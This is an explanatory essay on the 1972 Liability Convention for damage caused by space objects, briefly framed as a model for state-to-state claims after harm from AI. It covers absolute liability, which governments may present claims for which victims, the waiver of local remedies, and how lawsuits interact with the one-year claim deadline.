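# State-to-state claims for space damage, the unused Claims Commission, and claims after an AI disaster

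## The space damage treaty and how states claim for injured people

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), known to lawyers as the Liability Convention, is a United Nations treaty on who pays when a satellite, a rocket or a piece of one does harm in another country. Under it, one government pays another. If a falling rocket stage destroys a barn, the farmer cannot claim under the treaty herself, but her government may present a claim to the government of the country that launched the rocket. The two governments then negotiate through diplomats. If they have not settled after a year, either can call for a Claims Commission, a small panel that decides whether the launching country owes compensation and how much.

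States have used this procedure once in more than fifty years, and no Claims Commission has ever met. The procedure is relevant to AI harm because a state whose people are harmed by an AI system developed or run abroad may also have to seek compensation from another government. The Liability Convention is a rare case of states agreeing in advance how such claims should proceed for a new and dangerous technology.

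### Why one article was not enough

In 1932, the European scholar Vladimir Mandl proposed that spacecraft owners and operators should have unlimited liability for the damage they cause. Dembling, in *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities* (1970), traced the idea of such liability to him. Diplomats took up the issue after the first Sputnik in 1957, when it became clear that the heavier parts of a spacecraft would not burn up completely on the way down. In 1959, a UN committee listed open questions, including whether a claimant should have to prove fault and whether compensation should be capped.

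The treaty began with an American proposal of June 1962, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space that included a paragraph on liability, and on the same day it asked its outer space committee to prepare a liability convention promptly. The committee first wrote a general treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VII of that treaty, a single sentence, repeats the 1963 paragraph almost word for word. It makes a state liable for damage an object does to another party to the treaty or that party's people if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or supplied the territory or facility for it.

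States treated this rule as unfinished. Dembling, who had sat on the US delegation that helped draft the 1967 treaty, pointed out that the General Assembly resolution commending it to states also asked for work on a liability agreement to continue. Article VII left open whether it covered psychological injury, pollution by toxic fuel or a satellite jamming another country's communications. The Space Studies Institute recounts that the US Senate's foreign relations committee recorded its own understanding that the article covered only physical, nonelectronic damage. The gaps are clearest when the article is compared with what the drafters added later.

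| Question | Outer Space Treaty, Article VII (1967) | Liability Convention (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| What harm counts? | "Damage", with no definition | Death, injury, other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property |
| Must the claimant prove fault? | No mention of fault | No, for harm on the ground or to aircraft in flight; yes, for harm in space to another state's space object |
| Is there a ceiling on the sum? | No mention | No ceiling; payment should restore the victim's earlier condition |
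| What if several states took part? | Each is liable; no rule on shares | The claimant can demand the whole sum from any of them |
| How does a state claim? | No procedure | Diplomatic claim, then a Claims Commission |

The treaty sets no ceiling on liability, although some governments believed in 1970 that no treaty was possible without one. Dembling could point to recent nuclear agreements with overall limits of 100 and 120 million dollars.

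According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), negotiations began in 1963, the General Assembly reached agreement on the text in 1971, and the Convention entered into force in September 1972. The aim stated in its preamble is prompt payment of a "full and equitable measure of compensation to victims". The negotiators had a fairly narrow kind of accident in mind. Perry (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, describes them as mostly concerned with fragments of foreign, government-launched objects falling on their own territory.

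### Launching State, damage, absolute liability

A launching State is a state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for it. Several states can qualify at once. In Perry's example, Germany and France build a satellite and launch it from Kazakhstan, so all three are launching States, and each is liable for the whole of the damage. Private launches also count. If a piece of a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida lands on a house abroad, the United States is a launching State, and SpaceX owes nothing under the Convention. Many countries have statutes that let the government recover from the responsible company what it has paid.

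The treaty defines damage as loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property owned by a state, person, company or intergovernmental organisation. Perry reads this as excluding purely economic losses. It is unsettled whether mental anguish is an "impairment of health", and whether a relative's distress at someone else's injury counts.

Absolute liability means that the launching State must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. The state presenting the claim (the claimant State) must show that the space object caused the damage, but not why the object failed. Perry prefers the word "strict" because the launching State has one defence. It does not have to pay to the extent that it proves gross negligence, or intent to cause damage, on the claimant's side. It loses this defence if its own activity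 broke international law.

Dembling gave two reasons for dropping the fault requirement. The first was that proving fault would require a claimant to find the precise malfunction among thousands of interlocking parts, perhaps without access to the data, and a tribunal to decide what counted as reasonable care in a field with hardly any track record. His more basic reason was that launching is exceptionally hazardous, and the state that gets the main benefit should carry the risk it imposes on everybody else. Precedents included the 1952 Rome Convention, under which people on the ground could recover for damage from a foreign aircraft by proving causation alone. The drafters kept a fault rule for collisions between spacecraft, because both owners have chosen to operate in space and have accepted much the same risk.

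### Paying without having done wrong

International lawyers distinguish "responsibility" from "liability". A state is responsible when it breaks an obligation it owes to another state, and it must then make good the consequences. Liability, as the Convention uses the word, is a duty to pay for damage even if the state broke no rule. A government that took every precaution when licensing a launch can still owe compensation if the launch causes damage.

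Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty deals with liability, and Article VI with responsibility. Under Article VI, states are responsible for national activities in space, and must authorise and continually supervise those of private companies. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi 2008) explains that, on the prevailing interpretation, whatever a company does in space automatically counts as conduct of its state. This is a large departure from the ordinary rules, under which a state does not normally answer for private conduct as if it were its own. It came out of a Cold War compromise between the United States, which wanted private entities to be free to use space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them from it. Pedrazzi has argued for a narrower reading, on which a state that authorised and supervised a company properly could escape responsibility for the company's violation.

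A state can claim under the Convention for damage on the ground without settling any of this. It needs to identify a launching State and show damage and a causal link. Pedrazzi sees the rule as a way to fairly redistribute losses from an activity that is dangerous but benefits humankind. He concedes that commentators are far from agreeing that the duty to pay is independent of any wrong. Either way, the launching State owes full reparation, as it would for a wrongful act.

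Uganda's case shows what a state loses by not joining the Liability Convention. In May 2023 debris damaged property in the west of the country, and Ugandan agencies later concluded that it most likely came from SpaceX. Uganda was a party to the Outer Space Treaty but not to the Convention. According to Arnold Agaba's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* (McGill University, 2025), Uganda could still approach the United States under the older treaty or general international law, or its citizens could try American courts and agencies. Under general law, though, a claimant may have to prove fault, and the other state can plead defences that the Convention does not offer, such as necessity or force majeure (an irresistible outside event). Agaba also lists causation among the extra burdens, which seems overstated, since a claimant under the Convention has to prove it too.

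### How an injury to a person becomes a state's claim

Governments pursued claims against other states for injuries to their citizens long before spaceflight. Lawyers call this practice diplomatic protection. Espousal is a government's decision to adopt a particular case as its own. The practice rests on the legal fiction that an injury to a person is an injury to that person's state. Lawyers used this fiction because a private person traditionally had no standing to bring an international claim against a foreign state.

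The classic statement comes from the *Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* case of 1924. The Ottoman authorities had granted a Greek businessman, Mavrommatis, concessions for public works in Jerusalem and Jaffa. After Britain took over the administration of Palestine, Greece brought a case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, complaining that the British authorities were not honouring his rights. The dispute had begun between one man and a government, but the Court held that once a state takes up its national's case, the state is the claimant and is asserting its own right to have other states respect international law in their treatment of its people.

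The state therefore decides whether to bring the claim, how hard to press it and when to settle, and the injured person has no say in these decisions. Perry counts this among the Convention's most serious weaknesses, because victims lose the power that comes with suing in their own name.

Two conditions usually apply to diplomatic protection. First, the injured person must be a national of the claiming state, a rule Dembling called well settled. Second, the person must have exhausted local remedies, which means first seeking redress in the courts of the state said to be responsible, so that this state has a chance to remedy the harm itself. The Liability Convention relaxes the first condition and drops the second. If the state of nationality does not claim, the state where the damage happened or the state where the victim permanently lives may do so.

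A state can also suffer damage directly, for instance when debris hits a public building. It then claims for its own loss, without the legal fiction used in claims for injured people. The Convention covers both kinds of claim under the same procedure.

### The route on paper, and its one user

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The claimant State presents its claim to the launching State through diplomatic channels, normally within one year of the damage or of finding out which state is liable.
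2. The two governments negotiate. They have a year, which starts when the claimant State gives notice that it has submitted its documents.
3. If they have not settled by then, either of them can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one, and if one side names no member, the chair can sit alone at the other side's request.
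4. The Commission decides the claim and publishes an award, normally within a year. The award binds the two states only if they have agreed that it will; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

A case that used all the time allowed at each step, with no extensions and with the documents filed with the claim, would take about three and a half years from damage to award. Pedrazzi considers the liability rules the Convention's strength and this settlement procedure its main flaw.

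Canada is the only state to have made a claim under the Convention. After the Soviet nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for its own search and clean-up costs, and it accepted 3 million in a negotiated settlement in 1981. In 2025, Agaba still counted this as the only such claim. A Claims Commission can be set up only if the parties fail to settle a claim, so none has ever been formed. No government has yet used the Convention to claim for an injured person.

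Part of the explanation is luck. Falling debris has hurt almost nobody outside the space programmes. *頭上から落ちてくる巨大な「宇宙ごみ」* (2026), Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+'s Japanese version of a New York Times feature, mentions a single recorded case of debris striking a person, an Oklahoma woman in the 1990s who was practically unharmed. Much more debris is coming down now. The US Space Force issued nearly 820 re-entry alerts in 2025, up from 110 a decade earlier. In December 2024 a metal ring taller than a person hit farmland in the Kenyan village of Mukuku. Kenya is a party to the Liability Convention, but its officials first had to find out whose ring it was. They took months to confirm that it came from a French rocket whose debris had been orbiting the Earth for more than 16 years.

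## Getting a government to present the claim

Only governments can claim under the Liability Convention, so a person hurt by falling debris needs one that the treaty allows to claim for her and that is willing to do so. Up to three governments may qualify, but none is required to claim.

### Three possible claimants, in order

Article VIII ranks the states that may present a claim for a victim. The state of the victim's nationality comes first. If it has not presented a claim, the state where the damage happened may present one for anyone harmed there, including tourists, migrant workers and foreign companies. If neither has claimed, the state where the victim permanently lives may do so.

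The state of residence cannot claim once one of the other governments has given notice that it intends to, whereas the state where the damage happened is barred only if the victim's own government has actually filed. Article VIII sets no waiting period, so on its wording a government could file within days of an accident for every foreigner hurt on its territory. The treaty has no rule for resolving the overlapping claims if the victims' own governments filed later.

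General international law is much narrower. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, adopted draft articles on diplomatic protection. These keep the usual nationality rule and also require the victim to have been a national continuously from the injury until the government presents the claim. The Commission noted fears that dropping this requirement would lead to "nationality shopping", in which injured people change nationality so that a more helpful government will back their claim. The Liability Convention has no such continuity rule.

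Under the older law, no state could claim for an injury to a stateless person, as a US-Mexican claims commission held in 1931. The 2006 articles would let a state protect stateless people and refugees who live there lawfully and habitually, but the International Law Commission presented this as a development of the law. In *Al Rawi v Secretary of State for Foreign & Commonwealth Affairs* (2006), the United States was holding long-term residents of Britain, who did not have British nationality, at Guantánamo Bay. They wanted the British government to request their return formally, as it had done for British nationals. The English court held that the protection proposed in the articles was not yet part of international law.

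Under Article VIII, a country may claim for its permanent residents, whether or not they are refugees or stateless. A country may also claim for a stateless person injured on its territory, even if she arrived the day before.

Two years before the Convention opened for signature, the International Court of Justice (1970) rejected a fallback of this kind in general law. The *Barcelona Traction* case concerned a company incorporated in Canada whose business was in Spain. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Canada protested to Spain for several years and then stopped, for reasons it never fully revealed. Belgium, which put the Belgian shareholding at 88 per cent, brought a case on behalf of the shareholders. The Court held that only Canada could claim for the company. Canada's decision to stop did not entitle Belgium to step in, since a right that a state chooses not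 to use still exists. The judges also feared that letting shareholders' governments claim would produce competing claims.

For space damage, Article VIII reverses that result. If one government does not present a claim, the next in line can. Had debris from a third country's rocket wrecked the company's property in Spain, Spain could have claimed when Canada did not. Belgium still could not have claimed, because Article VIII does not provide for claims by the home state of a company's shareholders.

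### The people Article VII leaves out

Article VII excludes two groups of victims from the treaty. The first is the launching State's own nationals, who have to pursue their complaint against their government under that country's law. The second is foreigners who were taking part in the operation of the space object, or whom the launching State had invited to the immediate area of a planned launch or recovery. If a launch from Florida goes wrong, France may claim for a French tourist hit on a beach further down the coast, but not for a visiting French engineer hurt at the launch pad.

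The treaty does not cover harm to a national of the launching State, even one who has lived in another country for thirty years. Article VII has no special rule for dual nationals. Under the 2006 articles, one country of nationality may claim against the other if the person's ties to the claiming country are predominant, which depends on such things as where the person lives, works, pays tax and has family. But special treaty rules override those articles, and on a plain reading Article VII excludes anyone who holds the launching State's nationality.

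Joint launches widen the exclusion. A German victim of the German-French satellite launched from Kazakhstan has no claim against Germany, and it is unclear whether Germany could still claim for her against France.

Foreigners hurt inside the launching State are in a weaker position than those hurt elsewhere, because the State where the damage happened is also the defendant. A foreign resident can usually turn only to the government of her own country to present a claim, and a stateless resident has no government that can present one.

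Suppose that France, acting alone, launches a rocket and a stage falls on a market in Kenya. It injures 60 Kenyans, 25 visitors from India and 15 French citizens. None of them had anything to do with the launch. Five of the Kenyans live permanently in Germany and were visiting home. All four countries are parties to the Convention.

| Victims | State of nationality | State where the damage happened | State of permanent residence |
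|---|---|---|---|
| 55 Kenyans living in Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 5 Kenyans living in Germany | Kenya | Kenya | Germany, if Kenya does not act |
| 25 Indians living in India | India | Kenya, if India does not claim | India |
| 15 French citizens | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Kenya can claim for its 60 nationals and, if India does nothing, for the 25 Indians as well, so it can represent at most 85 people. If Kenya declines, India may still claim for its 25 nationals, and Germany for the five Kenyans who live there. The other 55 Kenyans then have no claim under the treaty. If India declines too, only the five Kenyans in Germany still have a government that can claim for them. No government can claim under the treaty for the 15 French citizens, however long they have lived in Kenya.

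The result also depends on which states have joined the treaty. Overheid.nl's *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects*, a Dutch government page tracking the treaty's membership, lists Tanzania as having signed in 1972 without ratifying. If the 25 visitors had been Tanzanians, their own government could not have used the Convention, but Kenya could still have claimed for them. If the same stage had hit them at home in Tanzania, no government could have presented their claim under the treaty.

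### Delivering the claim

Under Article IX, the claimant state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, typically as a formal note to the launching state's foreign ministry. A state that has no diplomatic relations with the launching state may ask another state to present the claim or otherwise represent its interests. It may also present the claim through the UN Secretary-General if both it and the launching state are UN members. The state it asks may refuse, and Article IX gives the Secretary-General no power to judge the claim or to make the launching state answer it.

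An intergovernmental organisation cannot present a claim for its own losses. If debris damaged property of the European Space Agency, which has accepted the Convention, a member state that is itself a party to the Convention would have to present the claim.

Türkiye joined the Convention in 2007 and declared that it would implement it only towards parties with which it has diplomatic relations. This undercuts Article IX, which lets countries without such relations present a claim through an intermediary or the Secretary-General. Their claim could still reach Türkiye, but Türkiye has said it will not apply the Convention to them. Overheid.nl records no objection from any other party. Kuwait made a narrower declaration in 1972, stating that ratification did not oblige it to apply the Convention to Israel, which became a party five years later. No claim has tested either declaration.

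### A government's freedom to refuse

All three paragraphs of Article VIII use the word "may". Nothing in the Convention obliges a government to present a claim, consult the victims or explain a refusal.

General international law leaves governments just as free. In *Barcelona Traction* the International Court of Justice called the state the "sole judge" of whether to protect its nationals, how far, and when to stop. It accepted that a government may decide on political grounds unrelated to the case. People who think their government has let them down have no remedy in international law and can only try their own country's law. The Court rejected Belgium's argument that this would leave a wrong without a remedy, reasoning that nobody is obliged to exercise a right.

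The International Law Commission kept this position in 2006. It had rejected a proposal to make protection compulsory when another state injures a person by breaking one of the most fundamental rules of international law, such as the ban on torture. Instead, it adopted Article 19, which recommends that a government give due consideration to taking up a case, especially after a significant injury. The government should also take the victims' views into account where feasible, both on whether to claim and on what to ask for, and pass on any compensation after reasonable deductions. The Commission acknowledged that these practices were not yet binding custom, although it saw growing support for some obligation to protect nationals against serious human rights violations.

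Some of that support came from national courts. In *Abbasi* (2002), a British citizen whom the United States was holding at Guantánamo Bay asked the English Court of Appeal to make the Foreign Secretary help him. The judges were deeply concerned that no court could review his detention, but they found no enforceable duty to protect citizens abroad. Given the government's published policy, a citizen could expect it to consider his request and weigh the relevant factors. If ministers refused to do that, a court could order them to, but it could not tell them what to say to the United States. The Foreign Office had already considered Abbasi's case, so he lost.

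Lawyers still rely on *Abbasi*, with mixed results. Bindmans' *Kanu v SoS FCDA Appellants Skeleton Argument* (2023) was written for an appeal over the rendition of Nnamdi Kanu, a British citizen, to Nigeria. It argued that a government cannot properly consider a request for help until it has formed a view on whether the other state broke the law. The High Court had rejected that argument.

South Africa's highest court, the Constitutional Court, went somewhat further in *Kaunda and Others v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2004). According to the Mail & Guardian's *When the state overrules constitutional rights* (2004), the applicants wanted the court to order the government to secure the release of 69 South Africans from Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea. The 69 were suspected mercenaries who feared an unfair trial and execution. The court did not grant the order, but it accepted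 that the government may have a duty to act against a gross abuse of human rights, in a passage that the International Law Commission quoted two years later. Where the evidence is clear, it said, a request for help would be "difficult, and in extreme cases possibly impossible to refuse", and a court could overturn a refusal.

These rulings help a victim of space debris only a little. She may be able to force her government to consider her case and reach a decision, but none of the claimants in these cases obtained an order requiring the government to make a particular demand of another state. They also complained of indefinite detention, rendition and possible execution, so somebody with a crushed roof, or even a serious accidental injury, would find it harder to argue that her government had to act.

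### Low settlements and who owns the money

A government that takes up a claim also controls the settlement. In a 2006 report to the International Law Commission, its special rapporteur on diplomatic protection, John Dugard, noted that states often settle for part of the loss, and that a victim may receive as little as 10 per cent of the claim's value. In the late 1990s, France and Russia agreed to give up 99 per cent of the sums that private people and companies could have claimed. In 1994, a Madrid court dismissed a complaint about a lump sum Spain had accepted from Morocco, because international practice allows governments to settle for less than the damage.

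Under the Liability Convention, the payment goes to the claimant state, and no article requires that state to pass it on to the victims. National law often does not require it either. In a 1932 British case, civilians who had suffered losses in the First World War sought a share of the reparations Germany had paid. They failed because the Crown had not acted as their trustee when it negotiated the treaty. A 1996 English judgment treated such payments as the absolute property of the state, which had at best a moral obligation to distribute them. Under American law, too, the money belongs to the United States, and Congress decides who gets it.

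In practice, governments usually pass awards on to the victims. Judge Parker, umpire of the US-German claims commission set up after the First World War, wrote that a government has complete control over an award it receives and could even give the money back. But he also believed that no government had ever withheld an award made for a named person, except in cases of fraud or mistake. He thought the confusion over this came from lump sums covering many claims, where no tribunal had fixed what each person was owed. Victims are therefore safer if their government files an itemised claim with a figure for each of them.

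Lump sums became common after the Second World War, when Eastern European governments paid for property they had nationalised. The United States, Britain and France each set up commissions to examine individual claims and divide the money. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights decided that an agreement providing for compensation could give the victims an enforceable right. Dugard still found no settled practice and no customary duty to pay victims. He called this one of the major inequities of diplomatic protection and proposed a new rule. He left his colleagues to choose between "shall" and "should" in its wording, and they chose "should".

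### Arguments over the discretion

The usual defence of this freedom is that a government answers to everybody in the country. Parker wrote that it must weigh "the larger interests of the whole people" as well as those of the claimant. It may be negotiating with the same state over trade, prisoners or military bases, and a formal claim could harm the public more than it would help the victim. Judges are badly placed to assess this because they see only one case, not the rest of the relationship.

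Discretion also lets governments screen out weak claims, which would otherwise use up time and goodwill needed for strong ones. The International Court of Justice noted that the rules in this area developed partly to prevent "abuses and friction" between states.

Critics reply that one injured person bears the burden of a policy that benefits everyone else. They also doubt the legal fiction behind the discretion, that an injury to a national is an injury to the state. The International Law Commission's commentary calls this fiction an exaggeration. If the injury were the state's, there would be no reason to ask whether the victim had kept her nationality, or to calculate damages from her loss.

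Both defences are weaker under the Liability Convention than in general law. A State that claims for damage on the ground is not accusing the launching State of breaking a rule, and the launching State agreed to such claims when it joined the Convention, so presenting one should cause less offence. Weak claims are also less of a problem, because the claimant State does not have to prove fault and a Claims Commission can reject a claim without merit. The foreign policy defence still has some force, since a government that depends on the launching State may be reluctant to claim against it. But it does little to justify a government keeping the money, because the diplomatic risk of claiming has passed by the time the government is paid.

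Article VIII limits the harm that one government's refusal can do, but it helps the most typical victim least. If a Kenyan who lives in Kenya is hurt there, all three places on the list belong to the same government. If that government declines to claim, only Kenyan law might compel it to. The Court recognised in *Barcelona Traction* that a country's own legislation may oblige it to protect its citizens abroad and give them a right to demand that protection. A party to the Convention could pass a law requiring its government either to present every well-founded claim for space damage or to compensate the victims itself.

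## Choosing between the treaty and the launching State's courts

A victim who does not trust her government to press a claim, or to pass on the money, may be able to sue in the launching State instead. Article XI of the Liability Convention leaves her free to do so, and it also lets her government present a claim without waiting for her to sue. But the government cannot present its claim while her lawsuit over the same damage is pending, and the one-year deadline in Article X makes it hard to try one and then the other.

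### No need to sue first

The general rule that a victim must first exhaust local remedies is demanding. Under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection, she must appeal as far as the law allows, and if the highest court chooses its own cases, ask it to take hers. She must also use any administrative procedure that can end in a binding decision, though she need not ask for discretionary favours. If she does not raise the essence of her case in these proceedings, her government cannot raise it later before an international tribunal. In the *Interhandel* case of 1959, Switzerland sought the return of a Swiss company's assets in the United States. The International Court of Justice held the claim inadmissible because the company had not exhausted its remedies in the American courts.

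Article XI(1) waives the requirement to exhaust local remedies for every claim under the Convention. A launching State cannot reimpose it for a particular accident, since international lawyers generally regard an express waiver in a treaty as irrevocable.

The traditional reasons for the rule fit a bystander poorly. *Second report on diplomatic protection* (Dugard, 2001) quotes a list that Edwin Borchard drew up in 1915, which begins with the presumption that a citizen who goes abroad has taken account of the remedies available there. This presumption is reasonable for a merchant who opens a business in a foreign port, but a Kenyan stallholder hit by a French rocket stage made no such choice. Some of Borchard's other reasons do not depend on choice. He thought a state was entitled to let its courts work without interference and to remedy the harm before it became a dispute between governments.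 A launching State could still make those arguments about falling debris, so the waiver is a real concession.

A lawsuit can also fail regardless of its merits. If a government agency carried out the launch, the launching State's own law may shield the agency from suit. In the *Rhodope Forest* arbitration of 1933, the tribunal accepted that a claimant has no local remedies to exhaust where the sovereign is immune. Six years later, in a railway dispute between Estonia and Lithuania, the Permanent Court of International Justice took a stricter view. It held that only the Lithuanian courts could decide whether they had jurisdiction, and that local remedies had to be exhausted unless those courts were clearly shown to have none. Without Article XI(1), a claimant State might have to wait through years of litigation only to learn that the launching State's courts could not hear the case. The victim's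 own courts are no substitute, because a state is immune from suit in foreign courts over its governmental activities, as the French law professor Kerrest (2001) pointed out in *Dispute resolution mechanism for damage caused by space objects*.

Courts that can hear the case will apply their own law, which may be less generous than the Convention. Hailbronner (1970), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft*, found strict or absolute liability for ultra-hazardous activities in all major legal systems, and Kerrest expected most courts to apply it to launches. But national law may still require fault, or excuse the defendant for an act of God or a third party's mistake. For damage on the ground, Kerrest knew of no national law that protected victims as well as the Convention.

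Speed was a further reason, since appeals through several levels of court could outlast the entire treaty procedure.

### Would a bystander have had to sue anyway?

International lawyers have disagreed about whether the rule would cover a victim of falling debris if Article XI(1) did not exist. In his 2001 report, Dugard listed the lack of a "voluntary link" between the victim and the state as a possible exception, and he set out the argument for it the following year. According to a draft report by the International Law Commission (2002), he thought it impractical and unfair to require people harmed by pollution, radioactive fallout or space objects from another country to sue in that country's courts. In the traditional cases, the foreigner had lived, owned property or done business in the state, and so had accepted the risk of having to use its courts.

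Dugard's colleagues were divided. Some had in mind the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, after which the ordinary local remedies rule would have required British victims of the fallout to sue in Ukraine. They considered this oppressive for people without much money. Others replied that the rule also protects the state facing the claim, and that most environmental treaties encourage foreign victims to use the courts of the country the pollution came from. Dugard had cited the Liability Convention as an example of states not insisting on local remedies, but one objection was that the Convention is a special regime. The Convention is weak evidence either way, because states might have included the waiver because they thought the rule would otherwise apply.

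Older cases do not settle whether the local remedies rule applies to people who have no voluntary link with the state. Canada did not insist on local remedies in *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration over fumes that had drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, but that may be because the United States was claiming for an injury to itself. In the *Finnish Ships* and *Ambatielos* arbitrations, tribunals applied the rule to people without such a link. The International Court of Justice heard arguments on the issue in two cases in the 1950s but did not rule on it in either.

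By the end of the 2002 debate, Dugard preferred to leave the exception out. He reasoned that harm from a wrongful act would be a direct injury to the victim's state, while harm from a lawful act was a matter of liability and fell outside diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission still included an exception in 2006. Article 15(c) excuses a victim who had no "relevant connection" with the state alleged to be responsible when she was injured, and the commentary gives property damage from a fallen space object as an example of when requiring lawsuits would be unfair. The drafters avoided the phrase "voluntary link" because it put too much weight on the victim's intent.

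Article 15 also excuses a victim if the courts offer no reasonable possibility of effective redress, if the state is to blame for undue delay, or if something manifestly prevents her from suing, such as a ban on entering the country. Poor odds or an expensive appeal do not by themselves show that the courts can offer no redress.

A Kenyan injured in Kenya would therefore have a good argument for escaping the rule even without Article XI(1). A French tourist hit on a Florida beach would have a weaker one, because she chose to go to the United States. Under the Convention neither has to sue first, because Article XI(1) waives the rule for bystanders and visitors alike.

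### When the state itself suffers the loss

The local remedies rule has never applied to a state's claim for its own direct loss. Dugard explained that such a state has its own reason for claiming, and that sending it to another state's courts would violate the principle that equals have no jurisdiction over each other. Canada claimed for direct loss over Cosmos 954, so Canada would have had a strong case for going straight to the Soviet government even without the waiver.

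Many accidents cause losses to both a state and private people. Suppose a rocket stage wrecks a state-owned power station and forty private houses. Under general international law, a tribunal would have to decide whether the claim was mainly about the state's loss or the homeowners', based on the subject of the dispute and the remedy the state sought. In the Tehran hostages case of 1980, the International Court of Justice treated the detention of American diplomats as a direct violation of the United States' rights, although the diplomats had suffered too. In the *ELSI* case of 1989, the United States argued that the local remedies rule should not apply to part of its claim because that part concerned the breach of a treaty. The judges disagreed, because the alleged damage to two American companies pervaded the whole claim.

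Article XI(1) makes this sorting unnecessary because it covers remedies open to the claimant State and to the people it represents.

### What a lawsuit blocks

Article XI(2) preserves the right of victims and governments to sue in the launching State's courts or apply to its agencies. But it bars a government from presenting a treaty claim for "the same damage for which a claim is being pursued" there. The bar also applies when a claim is being pursued under another international agreement that binds the states concerned, but Kerrest knew of no such agreement in 2001.

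The bar covers only "the same damage", not the whole accident, so if one of 85 victims sues, her government can still claim for the other 84. The bar applies no matter whom the victim sues, so a case against SpaceX in an American court blocks a treaty claim against the United States for the same loss. A lawsuit in any launching State's courts triggers it. For the German-French satellite launched from Kazakhstan, a victim who sued in Kazakhstan would also block a claim against Germany or France. A lawsuit in her own country would not block a claim unless that country was also a launching State.

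Under the English wording, the bar lasts only as long as the lawsuit. On Kerrest's reading, if the victim wins and collects full compensation, her government has no loss left to claim, but if she loses, her government may turn to the treaty. The French text refers instead to a claim that "est déjà introduite" (has already been brought). A launching State could argue that the bar is therefore permanent, because a case the court has dismissed was still "brought". Article XXVIII makes the English, French, Russian, Spanish and Chinese texts equally authentic.

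Kerrest thought the difference was slight and did not change the conclusion. That seems right, because the French phrase can also describe a case now before a court. A permanent bar would also fit poorly with the Convention's aim of full compensation, since a victim who lost on a technicality would lose her treaty claim as well.

There may be a way around the bar in Article XI(2), which stops a government from presenting a claim during a lawsuit but does not mention claims already presented. Read literally, it would allow the victim to sue after the government has presented its claim. The launching State would surely object to answering for the same loss in two places at once.

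### One year to present the claim

If a government did not know about the damage or could not tell whose object was involved, the one-year limit in Article X of the Convention starts when it finds out, or when a reasonably diligent government would have found out, whichever is earlier. After the metal ring fell on Mukuku, the months that Kenyan officials spent tracing it would not have counted against Kenya, provided that they had made reasonable efforts.

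The deadline applies even if nobody yet knows how bad the damage is. Radioactive debris, for instance, may cause cancers that appear decades later. A government that files within the year may revise its claim and add documents until one year after the full extent of the damage is known, so it is safer to file early with an estimate. Canada used almost the whole year before filing its claim over Cosmos 954.

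A government lower in the Article VIII order must also track the one-year deadline, because its own year may run out while it waits for the government ahead of it to act.

### A lawsuit that lasts too long

Article X does not pause its one-year deadline during a lawsuit, and Kerrest did not believe a court could decide such a case in that time. Suppose a stage from a French rocket injures a Kenyan stallholder at home, and the rocket's origin is known the same day.

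| Date | What happens | Can Kenya present a treaty claim for her? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | The rocket stage injures her | Yes |
| 1 September 2027 | She sues the launch company in France | No, because her lawsuit is under way |
| 10 March 2028 | The one-year period ends | No |
| 1 March 2029 | She loses, after 18 months | The lawsuit no longer blocks a claim, but the deadline passed almost a year ago |

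Even if she had sued the day after the accident, she would have lost in September 2028, six months after Kenya's deadline for filing a claim. Her best chance was to drop the case before 10 March 2028 so that Kenya could file in time.

If Kenya filed in March 2029 anyway, it could try two arguments that Kerrest raised and doubted. First, it could argue that because Article XI(1) does not require a victim to exhaust local remedies before a treaty claim, it must at least allow her to do so, and a strict one-year limit makes that impossible. But some cases settle within months, so that permission would have a use even under a strict limit. Second, under the opening of Article XI(2), nothing in the Convention shall "prevent" a lawsuit, and Kenya could argue that the threat of losing the treaty claim does prevent one. France would answer that the victim was free to sue, since she did.

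The last paragraph of Article X also helps France. The drafters considered claims that take time to develop, but allowed extra time only for working out the extent of the damage. Kerrest feared that a victim has to choose between the treaty and the launching State's courts, and the text supports that reading.

He regretted this, particularly for private launches. He thought it would make more sense for the victim to try the company first and keep the state's liability as a "safety net". The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on losses from hazardous activities also put the main liability on the operator. They treat state liability as accepted essentially for space activities.

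Kerrest suggested that the parties to the Convention could agree on an interpretation of Articles X and XI that keeps both routes open. Two governments could also solve the problem for a single accident, since Article XXIII lets states make agreements that supplement the Convention. In the summer of 2027, Kenya could have asked France to promise in writing not to rely on the deadline if the lawsuit failed, though France could have refused.

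Starting with the treaty is less risky, because the Convention does not stop a victim from suing after her government's claim has failed. By then, however, the time limit for lawsuits under French law might have expired.

### What each route offers

Lawyers do not always choose the route where liability is easiest to prove. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* was wrecked off Brittany in 1978, lawyers for the coastal towns sued in Chicago, even though an international convention already imposed liability without fault for oil pollution. Kerrest had expected the towns to use the convention in the French courts. He thought victims of space accidents might also prefer a national court, partly because judges may award more than a Claims Commission would. The Liability Convention also seems to leave out environmental damage, which a national court may be able to compensate.

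American law makes suing especially attractive. Kerrest wrote in 2001 that, under the US launch statute, the company or its insurer pays up to the maximum probable loss. The government then covers successful claims above that amount, up to 1.5 billion dollars, if Congress approves a compensation plan. Americans can also claim under this system, which they cannot do under the treaty.

Kerrest at first agreed with people working on the statute that the Convention would still require the United States to pay any damages above the statute's ceiling. He later concluded that this was wrong, because a victim who sues under the statute in practice gives up a claim under the Convention, so the ceiling applies in full.

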